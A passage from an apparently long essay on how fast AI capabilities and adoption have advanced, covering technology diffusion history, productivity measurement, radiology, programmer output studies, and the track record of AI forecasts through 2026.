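That is a real but modest change. Christiano similarly trusted skeptical expectations only a little more after losing, because his other predictions about AI had missed about equally often in both directions. Critics also tend to choose self-driving as an example because it was late, and Novella's other examples have the same problem.

### How far driving resembles software work

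Christiano thought driving was unusual among the jobs people do, because most minutes are easy but the driver must avoid mistakes in the rare dangerous ones, whereas programmers can take their time and test their work. Karpathy thought driving and programming were more alike, because a mistake in software that millions of people use can leak their personal data. He called the possible harm "almost unbounded".

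Both are right about different stages of the work. While a programmer is still writing, an error wastes a few minutes. After release, it may do as much damage as a car crash, or far more. Patel had objected that a coding agent would be much harder to release if it had to avoid mistakes for seven years, as a careful driver might. But he also noted that an agent writing code without a break would produce seven years' worth of human output in far less time, so even a very low error rate could cause frequent failures.

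The ability to retry makes the biggest difference. Suppose an AI system writes a correct program on half of its attempts, and a perfect test identifies the correct ones. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.5¹⁰ = 0.999

The system gains three nines without getting any better at programming. A car gets no second attempt at a collision.

Training data is also easier to get for software. Programmers have published enormous amounts of code, and a computer can test a new program immediately by running it. A car company has to wait for rare situations to occur on the road or build simulations of them. Its software also has to react within a fraction of a second, which limits how large a model it can use. Karpathy granted that anything purely digital was "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world. He noted that the coding agents Claude Code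 and Codex had hardly existed a year earlier.

Another difference, Patel suggested, is that much of the decade spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which current models already have to some degree. If so, applying AI to a new kind of work might be like bringing a finished self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy doubted that the models had enough general understanding for this to be true. Waymo's trouble with construction zones supports his caution, because its cars had already driven more than 100 million miles when it began offering freeway rides to the public.

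Retrying also helps only as much as the tests do. If a test wrongly accepts 5% of faulty programs, and half of all attempts are faulty, the share of accepted programs that are correct is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95

More attempts won't raise that figure. To reach 99.9%, a developer needs either a much better test or a system that makes far fewer mistakes. Some faults, such as security holes, appear only in rare conditions, and a good test for them can be as hard to build as the program itself.

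## From a capable system to changed work and a changed economy

A technology can work reliably for years before it raises a country's output. Its spread through firms, households and countries, called diffusion, is slow even when nobody doubts the technology, because people have to buy it, learn to use it and rearrange their work around it.

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Some economists concluded that enthusiasts had oversold computers. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, argued in 1990 that it was too early to tell, and compared computers with the electric motor. He restated the argument with newer figures in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000).

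### Electric motors in factories

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned the shafts, and belts carried the motion to every machine. Owners built their factories on several floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed, according to a History News Network retelling of David's work. The engine therefore determined where the machines stood and how work moved between them.

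Thomas Edison introduced central generating stations in 1881. At the end of that decade, electric motors still provided less than half of one percent of the mechanical power in American manufacturing. Their share reached about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904, but did not pass 50% until the 1920s.

Some of this delay was technical, because engineers did not have the main components of a universal electricity supply until around 1902. The real price of power had been falling by 1.3% a year, and it fell by 6.8% a year over the next decade.

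The rest of the delay came from the factories themselves. Many owners began with "group drive", in which an electric motor turned the shafts and belts for a group of machines. This added new equipment to an already expensive system without changing the factory's layout. The larger gains came with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor and let owners redesign the whole factory. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concluded that electricity's energy savings mattered less than the extra output factories got from the same labor and capital. David found that the spread of unit drive was closely associated with a surge in manufacturing productivity between 1919 and 1929, about forty years after Edison's first stations.

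David also showed algebraically that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after it has passed the halfway mark. Suppose a new method halves the cost of a product and accounts for a share *s* of output. Productivity, relative to the old method, is then

*P* = 1 / (1 − *s*/2)

If *s* follows an S-shaped curve, productivity grows fastest when *s* is about 59%. When *s* is 10%, the method adds only about a quarter as much to productivity growth as it does at the peak, even though its use is growing faster in percentage terms than it will at any later point.

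By David's figures, computers supplied 0.56% of the services American businesses got from their equipment in 1979 and 13.8% in 1990. So when Solow made his remark, the economy was about as far into computerization as factories had been into electrification at the start of the twentieth century. As factories had done with group drive, many companies also fitted the new technology to equipment they already owned, using personal computers as terminals for their mainframes.

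Critics objected that computers should have spread faster than electricity because their price fell much faster. David replied that the pace depended on how hard it was to change everything around the new machine, and that a lower price does little to make those changes easier. He also warned against using the dynamo's history to predict when computers would raise productivity, because nothing guaranteed that a surge would follow. Electrification shows that a useful technology can take forty years to raise productivity, but one case can't show how common such delays are.

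### How long technologies take to spread

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2008), Comin and Hobijn estimated adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country, for 15 technologies in 166 countries. They inferred each lag from the shape of the country's usage curve. For example, an American inventor patented a steamboat in 1788, but the growth of the US steam and motor fleet is consistent with adoption in 1813, a lag of 25 years.

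The average lag was 47 years and the median 35. The version that Comin and Hobijn (2010) published two years later gives an average of 45. These averages cover the whole world, and the United States and Britain adopted most technologies much sooner. Lags shrank by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the method to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years.

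| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

These estimates suggest that adoption is getting faster, at least for digital technologies, contrary to what Brooks told his reader. A recent invention can still spread slowly if it needs new equipment and infrastructure, as solar power and electric cars have.

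The newest figures probably exaggerate the trend. The data end in 2023, so they cannot include a forty-year lag for a technology invented in 2009, and countries that will adopt it late are missing. Fink and colleagues also measured 4G by how many people live within reach of a network, not how many use it.

People can adopt a technology soon after it is invented and still use it little. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies, but falling further behind in how widely they used them. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted about half as intensively as advanced economies do. The same distinction applies to AI, where an employee who asks a chatbot one question a week and a company that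 has rebuilt its work around AI both count as users.

### Investment that the statistics miss

Official statistics can also make a useful technology look unproductive. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) point out in *The Productivity J-Curve* that companies adopting a general-purpose technology have to train staff, redesign processes and reorganize data. National accounts record the hours spent on this work, but mostly don't record the valuable result as an asset.

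Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. For two years it assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI. The ten then return to production, and the new processes add four units a year.

| Year | Units sold | Measured productivity | Productivity with the redesign counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| 4 | 104 | 104 | 100 |
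| 5 | 104 | 104 | 100 |

In years 2 and 3, the firm seems to become less productive because the statistics leave out the redesign that ten workers were producing. From year 4, it seems more productive than it is because the statistics also leave out the new processes as an input. The dip followed by a rise gives the J-curve its name. The firm's underlying efficiency never changes in this example. If AI also made the firm more efficient, that gain would be in addition to these effects.

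For growth rates, the error from one type of investment is

true growth − measured growth = (*m* − 1) · *i* · (*g*ᵢ − *g*ₖ)

Here *m* is the full value of an investment, including its hidden part, for each dollar recorded in official statistics. Recorded investment is a share *i* of output and grows at rate *g*ᵢ, while the existing capital stock grows at rate *g*ₖ. If *m* is 3, *i* is 2%, investment grows by 30% a year and the capital stock grows by 10%, official figures understate productivity growth by 0.8 percentage points a year. Once investment grows more slowly than the capital stock, official figures overstate productivity growth.

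Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2021) estimated hidden investment from stock prices. If investors value a company at far more than its recorded assets, the difference may represent skills and processes that its accounts leave out. After correcting for hidden investment connected with computer hardware and software, they put US productivity at the end of 2017 at 15.9% above the official level. In the 2018 version of the paper, they calculated that companies would have needed to make $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment for each recorded dollar of AI investment to explain the entire shortfall in growth in 2017. They considered this plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when companies had spent much less on AI.

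The method depends on investors valuing companies correctly. If they overvalue AI companies, its estimate of hidden capital will be too high. The J-curve is also easy to misuse in the way promoters misuse the hype cycle. A firm that spends two years on a useless AI project shows the same dip in years 2 and 3, and the difference appears only in year 4.

### Radiology ten years after Hinton's advice

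Hinton said at a conference in Toronto in late 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He expected deep learning to outperform them within five years but allowed that it might take ten, and ten years have now passed.

AI has become very good at some of this work. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 105,000 women, radiologists who used AI to screen mammograms found 29% more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it, and did 44% fewer readings. US regulators have cleared hundreds of radiology tools. But the trial tested AI together with radiologists, and most cleared tools detect only one or a few conditions, so this evidence doesn't show that software can replace a radiologist for all kinds of scans.

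Hinton's advice about training was wrong. Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress in 2025 that American residency programs had offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015, although most of that increase was due to inflation.

One reason is that reading scans is only part of the job. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. The rest went on other work, such as talking to patients and colleagues, supervising examinations and teaching. If software took over all the interpretation and nothing else changed, a hospital would need 64% as many radiologists. It would need the original number again if demand for scans rose by

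1 / 0.64 − 1 = 56%

An increase of that size is plausible. After hospitals replaced film with digital images, which radiologists could read faster, imaging use in the United States rose by about 60% between 2000 and 2008. Faster reading was only one of the causes, but it made the extra scans possible.

Legal and payment rules also keep radiologists involved. Some malpractice insurers won't cover a diagnosis that software made alone, and American health insurers generally pay for a doctor's interpretation. A hospital that replaced its radiologists with software could therefore take on more risk and lose income, even if the software made fewer mistakes.

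Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiology supports him on some narrow tasks, but it also shows that a forecast of what software can do is little help in predicting employment unless it covers the rest of the job, the demand for the work and the rules on who may do it. All three can change. A system that could read every kind of scan, write the report and answer the referring doctor's questions would do much more of the job than the tools of 2016 or 2025.

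### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made the general case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which greatly changed the economy, but over decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the later stages of building useful products, deciding to adopt them, and reorganizing work around them. They argue that faster progress in methods does little to speed up the later stages, because those depend on how quickly people, organizations and laws change. They expect diffusion to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

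They also doubt that AI has spread as fast as headlines suggest. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but a survey put its share of working hours at only 0.5% to 3.5%. Even at the top of that range, if AI saved a quarter of the time in those hours, the gain for the whole economy would be

0.035 × 0.25 = 0.9%

A gain that size, spread over a couple of years, is hard to distinguish from the ordinary ups and downs of official productivity figures. Those figures are therefore a poor test, at this stage, of both optimistic and skeptical claims about AI.

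Narayanan and Kapoor later clarified, in a guide to the essay, that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable. In November 2025 they co-wrote an article with people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a strong form of artificial general intelligence, and that such a system, once deployed, would not be normal. The theory is therefore less of an alternative to rapid transformation than it first appears, because it now depends on a forecast of what AI will be able to do.

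People who expect faster diffusion point out that AI is software. A factory owner needed motors, wiring and often a new building, while an office worker can use a new model on the day it comes out. AI can also do part of the work of adopting it, such as connecting old databases, writing instructions and training staff. Suppose a company needs 100 weeks of work to reorganize, and AI makes 80 of them ten times faster. The total falls to

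80 / 10 + 20 = 28 weeks

The reorganization is then 3.6 times as fast, but better AI alone cannot bring it below 20 weeks. The company would also have to shorten the remaining work. The disagreement is largely about how much of the work is like those 20 weeks, which might be spent waiting for a regulator, negotiating with staff or persuading customers. New companies could avoid some of this work by designing their operations around AI from the start.

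### What programmers produce with AI

Software development is a good place to look for early effects, because programmers adopted AI quickly and leave detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers a target of doubling their completed pull requests (proposed code changes) within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so the paper treats its results as closer to an upper bound than an average.

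The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The average per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting it with that of colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate was that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave an average gain of only about 14% to 18%, which was not clearly distinguishable from zero, though these methods probably understate a gain that grows with use.

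Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and then grew further as they used it more. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code collections created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and that smaller gain could have been due to chance. Newer code also tends to use newer programming languages, so age may not be the whole explanation. Still, the pattern resembles the one David described, and it fits the idea that a technology helps most where people don't have to work around an old design.

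The added code created more review work. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't have to reverse more changes than before, but He and colleagues did not measure what the added code was worth. Spending on one of the tools rose about twentyfold in nine months, to $856 per developer per month.

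In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked output closer to the customer, from code changes to releases. They used records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases rose by 30%.

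The gains shrank further once the software reached the public. More new apps appeared in three of four large marketplaces after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or customers had not found them yet.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and later human work, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. To see what this implies, suppose that finished software *Y* depends equally on code *X* and human checking *H*, both starting at 1:

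*Y* = (0.5 · *X*⁻³ + 0.5 · *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. Doubling the code while checking stays the same raises finished software by 21%. Multiplying the code by ten raises it by 26%, and even unlimited code would add little more. Doubling both code and checking doubles finished software.

This is the best evidence so far for slow diffusion, because a large gain on one task led to only a small gain in output. But it comes from software production in which people still did the later steps, and the company that He and colleagues studied had already handed much of its code review to AI within a year. If automated review proves good enough, the bottleneck will move to another step, such as deciding what to build or finding customers, and output could rise quickly before that step limits it.

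### Companies, jobs and consumers

Consumers adopted AI far faster than companies reorganized around it. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, less than three years after its launch. These users needed only a phone or computer and an internet connection, and nobody had to approve a new process.

Companies have found it harder to turn use into savings. In a 2026 survey of 951 companies by the consulting firm Bain, nearly 40% of those that had measured their savings from AI reported savings of less than 10%, after aiming for 11% to 20%. Even so, 90% of the companies were raising their AI budgets. *Why the AI economy is like a bad dating app* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports these figures and an example from Amy Webb, a consultant who advises chief executives. One of her clients had run 14 or 15 AI pilots since the start of the year, and none had spread beyond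 the team that ran it. Webb said that companies often run pilots without their legal and computing departments and then start again from nothing. One client is weak evidence, but restarting each time would prevent a company from building the skills and processes the J-curve depends on.

The total effect on employment was still small. According to an Oxford Economics analysis cited by Lichtenberg, employers attributed 4.5% of US job losses to AI. Even this figure may be too high, because employers can blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway. The investor Marc Andreessen called AI a "silver bullet excuse" for companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic.

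Layoff counts also miss the jobs that companies never advertise. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for these in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using records from the payroll company ADP. They found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. But Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official employment records in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), and found almost no effect on earnings or hours. Both results could be right if employers adjust first by hiring fewer beginners, which would barely change the average for a whole occupation. Both studies mostly cover a period before AI agents could finish long tasks on their own, so they are better evidence about the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 than about the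 systems companies were buying in 2026.

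## Forecasts of AI that proved too slow

While companies were still working out how to use AI, the systems improved faster than most forecasters had expected. The evidence for this is better than most of the evidence on older forecasts. Since 2022, several research groups have asked large panels for dates and probabilities, set the criteria for judging them in advance, and checked the answers later, so nobody selected these forecasts for having failed.

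### The 2022 forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier tournaments, and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. They gave probabilities and tried to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer, and the institute published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

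Four of those questions were about what AI would be able to do. One was about AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems did so in July 2025. The other three were about benchmark scores. The table shows the probability each group had given to each actual outcome.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
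| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

One unlikely outcome doesn't show that a forecaster was wrong, because events with a 2% probability do happen. Four of them say more. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' chance of seeing all four would be

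0.023 × 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 = 0.00003

or about one in 32,000, and the experts' about one in 500. But the outcomes weren't independent, since better language models raised all four results. If they had always come together, the superforecasters' chance could have been as high as 2.3%. Even on that kinder reading they expected too little, but they may have made one large mistake and not four separate ones.

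Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as the other group, and both did far better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, where expecting little change tends to improve accuracy, but the same habit would have made forecasts of AI less accurate.

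### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at top AI conferences. Its surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes a further survey. The main question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone uses them that way.

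AI researchers surveyed in 2016 estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2061. In 2022 the date was almost the same, 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reported that by the 2023 survey it had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2047 yet, so the jump doesn't prove the earlier forecast wrong. But it shows that one year brought much more progress than researchers expected, because they would have had little reason to change a forecast that already allowed for that progress. Their forecasts for particular tasks changed less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, the expected date moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average shift was one year.

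The dates also depend heavily on the wording. Respondents asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities by fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years. When the question was about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the date was 2116. These gaps are larger than the 13-year shift. The shift is still informative because it compares answers to the same question, but 2047 is a poor guide to when such machines will arrive.

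One of the researchers' forecasts has since proved too slow. In 2023 they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. In the December 2024 survey, the median forecast was about 2054, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

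### What AI proved in 2026

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated solution to one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) shows that smooth fluid motion can break down in a finite time. Whether this could happen had been an open question for roughly 90 years. OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

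OpenAI tried its model on all six unsolved Millennium Prize problems, with as many as 10,000 AI agents working at once for about 88 hours. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) that a group of independent mathematicians used several proof checkers to confirm the next day that every step was valid.

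The median of about 2054 was therefore some 28 years too late. Later forecasts were better but still too slow. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That forecast isn't wrong merely because the event came early. But if the chance was the same each year, 60% over 15 years implies a yearly chance of

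1 − 0.4^(1/15) = 0.059

or about 6%, and AI solved the first one within a year. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had given 7% by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted it, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy".

AI's progress in mathematics had already suggested that forecasts might prove too slow. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 AI was solving problems written for top human experts. By July 2026, AI had made a significant research contribution on its own, for example on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes this contribution as an existence proof. AI had still solved nothing in the two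 hardest categories of Epoch AI's list of open problems when The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* called the Millennium problems as far out of reach for AI as for people, a judgment that held for only weeks.

### Time horizons

Mathematics is an unusual field, because a computer can check whether an answer is right. A broader measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures it in software work. Its researchers collect tasks that range from seconds to many hours and time skilled people doing them. They then have an AI system try each task and fit a curve to its successes and failures. A curve of this kind is

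*s*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵏ)

where *s* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon at 50% success, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. To find the horizon at 80%, set *s* to 0.8, which gives

*t* = *h* / 4^(1/*k*)

If *k* is 1, a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of three hours. These are the hours a person would need for the task, and the AI may finish much sooner. The tasks also have clearer instructions and a more definite way to score the result than most jobs do, so a three-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do any three hours of a programmer's day.

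The Forecasting Research Institute asked about this measure in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's median forecast and was about 90% of the other two.

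In late 2025, LEAP's median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the problems on a hard coding benchmark by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after that survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 33% that the experts had expected to take five years, as the institute noted in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the benchmark had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together solved three of them.

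### A survey that was nearly right

Not every group underestimated AI progress. AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, surveyed 421 people between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025 about what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. Epoch AI helped analyze the results. AI Digest reached most respondents through X and its own newsletter. Nearly three-quarters reported some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030, a view many skeptics would have called hype.

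| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
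| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Of the five benchmarks, the forecasters were almost exactly right on two, too low on two and too high on one. Many also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Those ranges contained it 70% to 87% of the time for the benchmarks, which is fairly close to 80%, but only 58% of the time for revenue.

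The near-perfect forecast of 40% on FrontierMath was partly luck, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) mentions that OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, midway through the survey. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median after it was about 10% too high.

The revenue forecast was the furthest off, only partly because its starting value was a few months old. Respondents who gave reasons often expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold even from a more current figure of $6.4 billion. Respondents also greatly overestimated how much ordinary Americans would worry about AI.

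This group of respondents was right about benchmarks, and its median date for human-level AI was 2030. The AI Futures Project, which helped create the survey, suggested in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that a naive reading would therefore put human-level AI on track for 2030. The inference is weak because respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted the benchmarks just as well, so the scores can't show whose date is better.

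### Todd's scorecard, company leaders and AI 2027

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and that experts had done better but had still underestimated it. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic. He thought that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

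Todd has a stake in the question. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. He also chose which forecasts to discuss. But most of the errors he reports are his own. As a LEAP panelist, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

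Superforecasters also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would have little visible effect on GDP and employment by now, which fits the slow diffusion described earlier.

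AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harder on company leaders. By September this small website had settled five well-known predictions, and only one, gold at the mathematics olympiad, had come true. Three of the four misses came from the heads of AI companies. Elon Musk had said AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would write 90% of code, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fourth was Hinton's prediction about radiologists. The site picks the loudest claims, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about company leaders in general. It also counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss, while Todd's rule allows a delay of up to three times the promised period.

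*AI 2027* is the most detailed of these forecasts. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. If that pace held, something the story places 30 months after publication, in October 2027, would happen between

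30 / 0.9 = 33 months and 30 / 0.7 = 43 months

after it, or from January to November 2028. So *AI 2027* was somewhat too fast overall, which makes it an exception among forecasts of this period, though closer than most. Even so, it was too low on revenue. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Its writers also described what they considered the single most likely path, and they thought there was a better than even chance that events would take longer.

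Company leaders therefore usually promised dates that were somewhat too early, while most forecasts by other people gave dates that were too late. A reader who moved all of these dates later would have made the promises more accurate but the forecasts less so.

### Why the forecasts were too slow

Todd blames two mistakes for his own errors. He had read percentage scores as if equal gains took equal progress. In fact, he writes, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as one from 10% to 20%. In the simple benchmark model described earlier, a system's ability minus the difficulty of the tasks equals

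ln(*s* / (1 − *s*))

where *s* is the score. On FrontierMath, the rise from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025 is a gain of 3.5 on this scale. Nine more months at the same rate would bring the score to 91%. Extending the percentages in a straight line gives only 70%, and the true figure was 94%.

Correcting the scale can't help much, though, if the starting score comes from a different test setup or a sudden jump. A forecaster who started from the score of about 24% that OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024 would have expected about 55% in September 2026 by either method.

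Todd's second mistake was to expect fast progress to slow again. AI had begun improving faster in 2024, and he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. LEAP's forecasts of time horizons show a similar pattern. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December 2026 would require the horizon to double about every seven months, the pace METR had found for 2019 to 2025. Since 2024 it had doubled about every four months, and at that rate it would pass six hours by the end of the year. Todd had predicted six hours, and in October he thought this was on track.

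The same experts gave 2030 as the median year for an eight-hour horizon. If the horizon were 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, it would then need to double only about every two and a half to three years to meet that date. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on spending or electricity, but there was no sign of one yet in the measurements. Medians for different questions can also be inconsistent with each other, because the median respondent may differ from one question to the next.

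A third possible cause is that people had heard so many failed promises about AI that they discounted every fast forecast. This would explain why critics saw a prediction like Schmidt's as fantasy. But nobody seems to have measured this effect, and the reasons respondents gave in the AI Digest survey suggest more ordinary errors. On Cybench, a hacking test, for instance, some didn't extend the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because these might bring more scrutiny.

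Forecasters can overcorrect for these errors, as they did on FrontierMath after o3. Many people revised their forecasts again in November 2026. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several of these revisions, including Dwarkesh Patel's, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Most of the earlier forecasts missed the same few advances, so someone who adds a large correction for each miss counts the same surprise many times.

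### Solar power

Forecasters have underestimated fast trends outside AI too. In the main scenario of its 2009 annual outlook, the International Energy Agency projected that the world's solar capacity would reach 244 gigawatts in 2030. The world passed that level in 2016, 14 years early. The scenario implied growth of about 12% a year from about 23 gigawatts at the end of 2009, but capacity grew by more than 40% a year.

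The agency made similar errors for years. Its outlooks repeatedly showed yearly installations leveling off soon after publication, but installations kept rising. The main scenario assumed that governments would keep their existing policies, so it was never meant as a plain forecast, though many readers used it as one. The repeated error looks like Todd's second mistake, since each new outlook showed recent growth about to end.

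### Whether the error depends on the type of forecast

People may expect too little of what AI can do and too much of anything that has to be built in the physical world. The 2022 tournament is an unusually fair test of this idea because the same panel answered both kinds of question in the same months. Participants underestimated AI on all four questions above but overestimated two climate technologies.

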